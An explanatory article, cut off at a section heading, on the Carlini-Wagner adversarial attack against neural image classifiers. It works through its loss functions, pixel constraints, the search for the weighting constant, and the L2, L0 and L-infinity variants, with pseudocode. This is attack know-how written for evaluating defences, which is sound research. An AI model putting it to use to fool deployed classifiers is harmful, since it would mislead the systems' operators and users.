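# The Carlini-Wagner attack on neural networks, and why it weakens on outputs that are not one-hot

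## What is an adversarial example, and how does a network turn its outputs into a decision?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a method for finding a very small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test a defence that had stopped earlier attacks, and other researchers then used it to test their own defences. The attack uses the raw numbers that a network computes just before its final answer. Most image classifiers compute one such number per class, and the attack works well on them, but it is less effective against classifiers that arrange their outputs differently.

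### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine learning system misclassifies it. A person looking at an altered picture of a panda still sees the panda, but the network names some other animal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and, in spam filters, to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after altering pictures that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly until it labelled them "ostrich". Over a sample of 64 altered pictures, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

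The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero with alterations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that even networks with random, untrained weights have adversarial examples, so these don't come from a flaw in one particular training run. For an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, a change of length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to flip the output, and a single step along the gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) produces such a change with probability at least 0.95.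 A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$, so, constants aside, the change is about 2% of the picture's length as a vector. The proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. It gives reason to expect adversarial examples in nearly all networks, but it is not a measurement of any trained classifier.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition: $x'$ is an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ if the network misclassifies $x'$ and $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a small limit. An evaluator can fix $\epsilon$ and look for the worst input within it, or can leave the limit open and look for the nearest input that the network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in the second form, and the Carlini-Wagner attack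 keeps to it. Writing $\delta$ for the change and $t$ for the wanted wrong class:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ receives class } t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the valid range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so practical attacks find a small change that may not be the smallest. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can therefore only bound robustness from above. A successful change of length 0.5 proves that the minimum is 0.5 or less, but failing to find a change that short doesn't prove that the minimum is larger, because a better attack may still succeed.

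### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The restriction to small changes limits the attacker's capabilities. The Carlini-Wagner attack assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, all its weights and any defence built into it. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between grey-box.

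White-box access is more than an attacker has against many deployed systems, but there are two reasons to assume it. The first is Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-held rule in security engineering that a system should stay safe even when its design leaks. The second is that white-box access gives the hardest test. Several works make this point, including *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which describes white-box evaluation as the most common kind because it allows the strongest attacks. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and Wagner add that secrecy protects a network less than it seems to, because an attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the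 target.

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "airplane" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. The untargeted attack is easier, because it can be done by running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Success rates from targeted and untargeted experiments are therefore not comparable. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report an average case with a randomly drawn target, a best case with the easiest target for each image, and a worst case with the hardest.

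### Three distances

Attack papers mostly measure the change with one of three distances. $L_0$ counts how many values changed, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Take a greyscale image of four pixels, $x = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.9)$, and alter it in two different ways:

| Altered image | Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
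| (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$ | 0.4 |
| (0.45, 0.75, 0.75, 0.65) | (+0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25) | 4 | $\sqrt{4 \times 0.0625} = 0.5$ | 0.25 |

Both changes have the same $L_2$ length, but the top one is smaller in $L_0$ and the bottom one is smaller in $L_\infty$. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once in $L_0$, no matter how many of its three colour values have changed.

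None of these distances matches human perception exactly, and for some tasks they are irrelevant. Someone disguising a malicious program cares whether it still runs as intended, not how many bytes differ. Carlini and colleagues defend the distances as a minimum standard, because a network that fails against small $L_p$ changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, though withstanding such changes guarantees little.

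### Softmax and thresholds

The last layer of a classifier produces a list of raw numbers called logits, $z = (z_1, z_2, \dots)$, which can be positive or negative and of any size. One more step turns the logits into a decision, and designers have several options for that step. The examples here all use the same four logits, $z = (2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$.

In one-hot encoding the network has one output per class, and the training target for class $k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The softmax function turns $M$ logits into $M$ probabilities that add up to 1:

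$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp(z_i)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability (the argmax). In the example, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.11, so the network predicts class 1. The softmax's exponential preserves order and all classes share the same denominator, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability. We can therefore find the predicted class by comparing logits, without computing the softmax. In a one-hot network, the logit is thus the class score, meaning the number that is largest for the predicted class.

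A multilabel classifier decides on each label separately, because one photograph may contain a person, a dog and a car. Each logit goes through its own sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(-z_i))$, and the label applies if the result exceeds 0.5, that is, when $z_i$ is positive. It does not matter which logit is largest. The four example logits give 0.88, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.55, so labels 1, 3 and 4 apply and label 2 does not. With $n$ labels there are $2^n$ possible answers. That makes 16 in this example and about a million for VOC2012, a photograph collection with 20 object labels that *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses in its experiments.

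### Codewords

A codeword network assigns each class a codeword, a string of bits written as +1s and −1s, and trains each output to reproduce one bit. This scheme, called error-correcting output codes (ECOC), is much older than the interest in adversarial examples. In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri's *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* treated learning as sending the identity of the correct class over a noisy channel, where scarce training data and imperfect learning cause errors. If the codewords differ in enough places, the output is still closest to the correct codeword when a few bits are wrong.

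Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, brought the scheme to deep networks in 2019, as a way of making them harder to attack. In their version the logits first pass through the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The class score is the inner product $\tanh(z)\cdot C_k$: multiply each squeezed output by the matching bit of codeword $C_k$ and add up the results. The class with the largest score wins. To get probabilities, Verma and Swami set negative scores to zero and divide by the total:

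$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\ 0)}$$

A code of length 4 is small enough to decode by hand. For the example logits, $\tanh(z)$ is about $(0.96,\ -0.76,\ 0.46,\ 0.20)$. The score of class 2, whose codeword is (+, −, +, −), is then $0.96 + 0.76 + 0.46 - 0.20$, or 1.99 before rounding the terms. All four classes:

| Class | Codeword | Class score | Probability |
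|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +, +, +) | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (+, −, +, −) | 1.99 | 0.46 |
| 3 | (+, +, −, −) | −0.46 | 0 |
| 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 1.46 | 0.34 |

Class 2 has the highest score, although it had the lowest probability under the softmax. Each logit in a codeword network corresponds to a position in the codewords rather than to a class, so a strongly negative logit raises the score of every class that has a −1 in that position. The first logit settled the one-hot decision but does not affect this one, because every codeword starts with +1 and the first output therefore adds the same 0.96 to each score.

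The signs of the four outputs are (+, −, +, +), which matches no class's codeword. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and this string is at distance 1 from the codewords of classes 1, 2 and 4. Dietterich and Bakiri's basic rule, which picks the nearest codeword by Hamming distance, would therefore tie. The inner product also depends on the size of each output, so it breaks the tie in favor of class 2, whose codeword disagrees only with the output of smallest magnitude, 0.20.

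These four codewords are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows have inner product zero. The inner product is the number of positions where two rows agree minus the number where they differ, so any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. The Hamming distance between any two codewords is therefore 2 in the length-4 code and 8 in the length-16 Hadamard code. Verma and Swami use ten rows of the length-16 code for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Plotkin's bound implies that no set of ten 16-bit codewords can have every pair more than 8 apart.

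A code with minimum distance $d$ can correct up to $(d-1)/2$ wrong bits, rounded down, so a distance of 8 allows three corrections and a distance of 2 allows none. The length-4 code has distance 2 and is therefore useful only as an illustration. One-hot encoding can't correct errors either, because any two one-hot targets also differ in two places. Correction also depends on the bits going wrong roughly independently. A code with distance 8 can't correct a disturbance that flips five bits together, so Verma and Swami spread the bits over several separate networks in their stronger models.

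### Measuring success and distortion

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wanted. For a targeted attack on a one-hot or codeword network, that output is the target class. For multilabel classifiers, Tondi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the whole label vector matches the target, so an attack that gets 19 of 20 labels right fails. They separately report the share of individual labels changed.

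Distortion is how much the attack altered the image, and papers often express it as mean squared error (MSE) or peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Both are $L_2$ distance adjusted for image size. For an image of $n$ values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}, \qquad \text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) defines PSNR for pixel values from 0 to 255, which gives the same result. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 40 decibels the typical pixel has changed by 1% of the full range, or about two and a half steps out of 255, and at 20 decibels by 10%. Both changes to the four-pixel image above have an MSE of 0.0625 and a PSNR of 12 decibels, which anyone would notice. In the paper's experiments, the attacked CIFAR-10 images have a PSNR between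 about 37 and 40 decibels. The attacks on MNIST codeword networks needed much larger changes, at 20 to 22 decibels.

Tondi and colleagues print a formula for the square root of the MSE, but their figures fit the MSE itself. For example, they list 0.00019 for an attack on traffic-sign images. If that were the square root, it would equal a twentieth of one brightness step, too little for an ordinary image file to record. As an MSE, it corresponds to about 37 decibels, close to the 39 that Zhang and colleagues give for the same attack on the same kind of network.

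Success rate and distortion have to be read together, because papers usually average distortion over successful attacks only. An attack that fails on every difficult image will therefore have a misleadingly low average. In one of the multilabel tests by Tondi and colleagues, a competing attack has the lower MSE but fails on a further 16% of the images, which arguably needed larger changes.

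## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack work, step by step?

The attack starts from the constrained problem given earlier, which is to find the shortest change $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ receives class $t$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent, the usual optimisation method for neural networks, can't solve this directly. It takes small steps in the direction that lowers some number fastest, but "receives class $t$" is a yes-or-no condition, and most small steps don't change the answer. A step can also push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore rewrote the problem so that gradient descent can solve it. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) attributes the attack's small perturbations to three choices: a loss computed on logits, a change of variables that keeps the pixels valid, and a search for the right balance between loss and distance.

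### From a condition to a loss

The class condition gives way to a function $f$ that is at most 0 exactly when the attack has succeeded. With $x' = x+\delta$ for the altered image and $C(x')$ for the class that the network predicts:

$$C(x') = t \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(x') \le 0$$

Many functions have this property. In a one-hot network the largest logit decides the class, so one candidate is the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit, cut off at zero:

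$$f_6(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Bigr)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. For the example logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ and target class 3, $f_6$ is $2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$. A gradient step on $f_6$ raises logit 3 relative to logit 1. The other two logits don't affect $f_6$ unless one of them exceeds logit 1. Once logit 3 matches the largest other logit, $f_6$ is 0 and its gradient vanishes, so it stops pushing the image away from the original.

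The function then moves from the constraints into the objective, with a weight $c > 0$:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that } x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a sum of this kind, usually with cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers, $-\log F_t$, where $F_t$ is the softmax probability of class $t$. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table shows the results from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) for the version with the change of variables. Each cell gives the mean $L_2$ distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The notation $(e)^+$ means $\max(e, 0)$, and softplus, $\log(1+\exp(e))$, is a smooth version of it.

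| Loss | Formula as printed | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$ (cross-entropy) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i\ne t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\ne t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
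| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The three losses on plain probabilities, $f_2$ to $f_4$, fail in about half of the average cases and more than three quarters of the worst ones, so their short distances are misleading. The worst-case distance of 2.93 for $f_2$ is the mean over only the 18% of attacks that succeeded. With a different method of keeping pixels valid, the same loss succeeded in 53% of the worst cases, and the mean distance rose to 18.90.

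Of the four losses that always succeed, $f_6$ gives the smallest changes, and cross-entropy gives changes 25% larger in the average case. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but in this table it is the worst only among those four. The changes from $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ differ in size by about 3%, so the exact formula matters much less than whether it uses plain probabilities.

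### Errors in the printed formulas

Three of the seven formulas, $f_1$, $f_4$ and $f_5$, don't meet the definition of $f$. Cross-entropy is $-\log F_t$, so the printed $f_1$ equals $\log F_t + 1$, and minimising it would lower the target's probability. The printed $f_5$ contains the logarithm of $2F_t - 2$, which is undefined because a probability never exceeds 1, so $2F_t - 2$ is never positive.

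The errors in $f_1$ and $f_5$ probably come from an earlier version of the paper, which posed the untargeted problem. Its formulas used the probability $F_s$ of the correct class $s$, and minimizing either $-\text{loss}_{F,s}(x') + 1$ or $-\log(2-2F_s)$ moves the input away from $s$. The obvious repair for the targeted $f_5$ is $-\log(2F_t)$. But this is cross-entropy minus a constant, so it would have the same gradient as a repaired $f_1$ and should give the same distances. The measured distances are 3.58 and 4.35, so the experiment must have used a different formula for at least one of them.

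The fourth loss, $f_4$, satisfies only half of the definition. A probability of 0.5 or more guarantees that class $t$ wins, but class $t$ can also win with 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3 each. $f_4$ is still positive then, so the attack changes the image more than necessary. The recommended loss, $f_6$, has none of these problems.

### Why plain probabilities make poor losses

When a network classifies an image confidently, small changes to the image barely change the output probabilities. The derivative of the target's probability $F_t$ with respect to its own logit is $F_t(1-F_t)$. If the target's logit is 14 below the largest logit, $F_t$ is about one in a million, and so is the derivative. At the boundary between two classes, $F_t$ is about 0.5 and the derivative is about 0.25. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ around the original images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest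 adversarial examples.

No single $c$ suits both ends of that path. Moving the image by a small distance $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon$ to the distance term and takes about $c\cdot|\nabla f|\cdot\epsilon$ off the loss term, so the move only pays if

$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f|}$$

At the original image this requires a $c$ of about a million ($2^{20}$), while near the adversarial example a value just above 2 is enough. If $c is small, the image never changes from the original. If $c$ is a million, the loss term far outweighs the distance term as soon as the gradient grows, and descent follows whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest, even if the resulting change to the image is large. Carlini and Wagner tried values of $c$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ and found that the average constant for $f_4$ was $10^6$, which is consistent with this reasoning.

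It is puzzling that Carlini and Wagner give the two gradient figures for $f_1$. The derivative of $\log F_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $1 - F_t$, which is close to 1 at the original image, so targeted cross-entropy has no vanishing gradient there. The argument fits $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ much better, and those are the losses that fail in the table. It also explains why $f_5$, which contains a logarithm, does nearly as well as the logit losses. The logarithm helps only while the probability is large enough not to be rounded to zero, a limit that mattered when the attack was used against defensive distillation.

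Logits avoid the problem because they change steadily. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gradient therefore stays roughly the same along the whole path, and so does the useful range of $c$.

### Keeping the pixels valid

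Szegedy and colleagues relied on L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that accepts upper and lower limits on each variable. To be free to use other optimisers, Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing the limits from outside:

- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then cuts every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1. This interferes with optimisers that have momentum, meaning that they carry over part of the previous steps, because the cut changes the image behind the optimiser's back.
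- Clipped gradient descent lets the variables leave the range and clips them only inside the loss, as $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. A variable that has drifted to 1.3 then has no influence on the loss, so its gradient is zero and descent can't detect that a lower value would be better.
- The change of variables replaces each pixel with a function that can't leave the range:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\tanh(w_i) + 1\bigr)$$

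The optimiser now adjusts $w_i$, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to $w_i = 0$, and a pixel of 0.9 corresponds to $w_i = \text{arctanh}(0.8) \approx 1.10$.

This substitution has a flat region of its own. The pixel moves by $\frac{1}{2}(1-\tanh^2 w_i)$ per unit of $w_i$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.18 for a pixel of 0.9 and almost nothing near pure black or white. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$. The published code for the $L_0$ version (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) avoids this by multiplying the pixel values, which run from −0.5 to 0.5, by 1.999999 instead of 2 before taking the arctanh. A white pixel then starts at $w_i \approx 7.6$, where the slope is about 0.0000005. Such small slopes matter on MNIST, where most of each image is black. Adam, the variant of gradient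 descent that the attack uses, largely compensates for them because it divides each variable's step by the size of its recent gradients.

The measured benefit of the change of variables is modest. With $f_6$ in the average case, it gave a mean distance of 3.47, against 4.11 for clipping and 3.41 for projection, so it is clearly better than clipping, but projection does equally well. The change of variables is also more convenient, since it works with any optimiser and doesn't disturb momentum.

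### The search for c

A simplified case shows what $c$ does. Suppose that the target's logit trails the leader by 2 and that the gap closes at a constant rate of 4 per unit of distance. After a move of length $s$ in the best direction, the remaining gap is $2-4s$, so the attack minimises

$$s^2 + c\cdot\max(2-4s,\ 0)$$

The class changes at $s = 0.5$. Before that point the derivative is $2s - 4c$, which is zero at $s = 2c$. If $2c$ is less than 0.5, the minimum lies short of the boundary and the attack fails, even though an adversarial example exists at distance 0.5. From $c = 0.25$ upwards, the minimum sits exactly at the boundary:

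| $c$ | Distance $s$ | Remaining gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | failure |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | failure |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | success |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | success |

For an initial gap $m$ and a gradient of length $g$, the boundary is at distance $m/g$ and the threshold for $c$ is $2m/g^2$. If all the logits of a network were ten times larger, the distance would stay the same but the threshold would fall to a tenth. The right $c$ therefore does not measure robustness by itself, and it differs between networks and between images.

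In the simplified case, a $c$ that is too large does no harm because the loss is cut off at zero. The smooth loss $f_7$ has no cut-off, so it keeps falling as the lead grows, even after the class has changed. On the same problem, it gives the correct distance of 0.5 at $c = 0.5$, but about 1.04 at $c = 5$. A search over $c$ removes most of this disadvantage, which may be why $f_7$ came so close to $f_6$ in the experiments.

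Real networks are nonlinear, and on them a large $c$ can cause problems even with $f_6$, because the distance term then has little effect on the first steps of gradient descent, which can lead to a poor solution. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but the distance grew as $c$ increased. The smallest $c$ that worked was usually the best choice. Its solution was within 5% of the best one found at any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

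The attack finds this value with a modified binary search. It starts from a very small $c$ and raises it until an attempt succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest failing and the smallest working value. In the simplified case, a search that starts at 0.001 and multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then succeeds at 1. It then tries the midpoints 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.241. After nine attempts, the smallest working value is 0.269, close to the true threshold of 0.25.

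Each attempt is a complete run of gradient descent, so the search takes a lot of computation. To compare the seven losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradient steps per attack. This was usually more than needed, as Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Later users often use far fewer steps. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes 9 search steps, a first $c$ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01 as common settings, and combines them with 50 iterations in total per run, so an attack takes at most 450 gradient steps. Attacks listed as "CW" in two different tables can therefore differ in computation by a factor of hundreds.

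Fixing $c$ avoids the search for it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions this as a way to speed up the attack, which is often much slower than others. But the attack may then report a failure where another value of $c$ would have succeeded, which makes the network look more robust than it is. In the simplified case, this would happen with $c$ fixed at 0.2.

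That risk is greatest for networks trained to resist attacks. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), networks trained on adversarial examples often need a higher $c$ than ordinary ones. This fits the formula $2m/g^2$ if such training makes the logits less sensitive to the input, since halving $g$ quadruples the threshold. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the best $c$ varies by orders of magnitude across images and models, and proposes estimating it during the descent instead of running a separate search for it.

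### Confidence, restarts and rounding

With $f_6$ the attack stops at a tie between the target and the strongest other class. The final version of the loss lowers the cut-off from 0 to $-\kappa$:

$$f(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Bigr)$$

This margin loss stops decreasing once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, the confidence. In the simplified case, setting $\kappa = 2$ raises the required distance from 0.5 to 1 and the threshold for $c$ from 0.25 to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ when they want the smallest change.

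A larger $\kappa$ is useful when the adversarial example has to fool a second network that the attacker can't inspect. If the target class only ties with another class on the first network, the example may well fail on the second. A clear lead leaves room for differences between the networks. To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked the first and tried the resulting examples on the second. The share that also fooled the second network rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about 20. A lead of 20 logits means the first network gives the target class about 485 million times the probability of the next most likely class.

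Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The $L_2$ attack therefore runs from several random starting points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner reported that restarts reduced the distortion by 12% on average. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all found solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much faster.

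The optimiser treats pixels as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack ends by rounding $255(x_i+\delta_i)$ to the nearest integer. Earlier work could mostly ignore this step because rounding has little effect on a change of 10% per pixel. The changes here are much smaller. On CIFAR-10 the average targeted attack has an $L_2$ length of 0.33, which is about one and a half brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values. Rounding can shift each value by up to half a step, which is enough to undo an attack that stopped right at the boundary. If it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack succeeds again. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, and all their success rates are for the rounded images.

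### The complete L2 attack

Put together, the $L_2$ attack searches for the $w$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \Bigl\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Bigr\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Bigr)$$

where $f$ is the margin loss. The procedure below leaves out the restarts. It follows the paper and the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another software library:

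```
input: image x, target class t, confidence κ, small starting value of c
best ← none;  low ← 0;  high ← none

repeat for each search step:
    w ← arctanh(2x − 1), with x kept just inside the range 0 to 1
    repeat for each iteration:
        x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        f  ← max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)
        if f = −κ and x' is closer to x than best is:
            best ← x'
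        w ← one Adam step on  ‖x' − x‖² + c·f
    if any x' in this search step reached f = −κ:
        high ← c
    else:
        low ← c
    if high exists:
        c ← (low + high) / 2
    else:
        c ← c times a fixed factor

round best to whole pixel values and repair it if necessary
return best
```

Because the procedure remembers the closest success from all search steps, a later attempt with a worse $c$ can't spoil the result.

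The network has to supply logits. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the page that accompanies the published code, instructs users to run the network without its softmax. The $L_0$ program stops with an error message if all outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, because the user has probably supplied probabilities. The program doesn't check whether the outputs are class scores, so it would not catch a network in which each output stands for one bit of a codeword.

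For an untargeted attack, the correct class $s$ takes the target's place and the difference changes sign. *Torchattacks* (2020), the description of an attack library for the PyTorch framework, gives this form next to the targeted one:

$$f(x') = \max\Bigl(Z(x')_s - \max_{i\ne s} Z(x')_i,\ -\kappa\Bigr)$$

One run of this attack takes less computation than nine targeted runs on a ten-class network, but it may end at a class that doesn't have the nearest boundary. This is because the gradient always points towards whichever other class currently has the highest logit. In the example with logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, class 3 trails class 1 by 1.5 and class 4 trails it by 1.8. If the first gap closes at a rate of 2 per unit of distance and the second at a rate of 4, class 3 is 0.75 away and class 4 is only 0.45 away, but the attack starts by moving towards class 3.

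*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* points out that the attack may find a perturbation larger than a given limit $\epsilon$. To calculate the success rate within $\epsilon$, an evaluator has to measure each perturbation afterwards and count any larger than $\epsilon$ as a failure.

### The L0 version: freezing pixels

The $L_0$ distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The $L_0$ attack therefore runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly to find pixels that don't need to change. The first run may change every pixel. After each successful run, the $L_0$ attack picks the pixel that contributed least, freezes it at its original value, and runs the $L_2$ attack again on the rest. When the $L_2$ attack fails, the $L_0$ attack returns the last successful result.

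The attack measures a pixel's contribution by multiplying $\delta_i$, the amount the pixel changed, by $g_i$, the gradient of $f$ with respect to that pixel. Suppose one pixel changed by 0.3 where the gradient has size 0.1, and another changed by 0.1 where the gradient has size 2. The products are 0.03 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel even though it changed three times as much. Freezing the pixel that changed least is simpler, but when Carlini and Wagner tried it, the final images had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

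The printed rule freezes the pixel with the smallest $g_i\cdot\delta_i$. Read literally, this would freeze the most useful pixel first, because a change that lowers $f$ makes this product negative. Carlini's program uses absolute values, which is clearly the intention. It also takes the gradient of the whole objective instead of $f$ alone, which is sensible because $f$ is flat once the attack has succeeded.

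Freezing one pixel per round would be slow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attack that ends with 16 changed pixels would need 768 rounds. The program speeds this up in several ways:

- It freezes several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number still changed. If all 784 pixels have changed, that is nine in the first round.
- It starts each round from the previous solution instead of the original image. Freezing a few unimportant pixels barely alters the solution, so descent has little left to do.
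- It ends a round at the first success, without refining the $L_2$ distance.

The search for $c$ is simpler than in the $L_2$ version. The attack starts with a very low value, such as $10^{-4}$, doubles it after every failure and gives up beyond a fixed maximum. The final set of pixels is minimal in the sense that the attack could not freeze any more of them. A different, smaller set might also have worked, but the attack can miss it because it never reconsiders a frozen pixel.

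### The L-infinity version: a shrinking limit

The $L_\infty$ distance has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise $c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$ directly, with very poor results. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The distance term reduces only the first change, while the loss term can increase the second. After the next step the second change is larger and the reverse happens, so descent can alternate between the two pixels without making progress.

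Their solution penalises every change above a limit $\tau$ at the same time:

$$\text{minimise } c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \bigl(|\delta_i| - \tau\bigr)^+$$

The paper prints $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, which would not penalize darkened pixels. In the earlier four-pixel example, with $\tau = 0.25$, the change $(0,\ +0.3,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ has a penalty of $0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20$ with absolute values, but only 0.05 without them, because the printed formula ignores the largest change, $-0.4$. The alternative change $(+0.25,\ +0.25,\ +0.25,\ -0.25)$ has no penalty because none of its values exceeds $\tau$ in size.

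The limit $\tau$ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer stay below the limit. Reaching 0.013, the average for a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. Because the limit falls in steps of 10%, the final value can be about a tenth larger than the smallest one the attack could reach. The constant $c$ again starts very low and doubles after each failure. Because the attack reuses earlier solutions, the whole procedure takes about as long as one $L_2$ attack from a single starting point.

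## Why did it beat the attacks that came before it?

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the best earlier ones. On ordinary networks it usually found smaller changes to the input. It also succeeded every time on networks protected by defensive distillation, which stopped the earlier attacks. It got past this defence mainly because its loss uses logits.

### The earlier attacks

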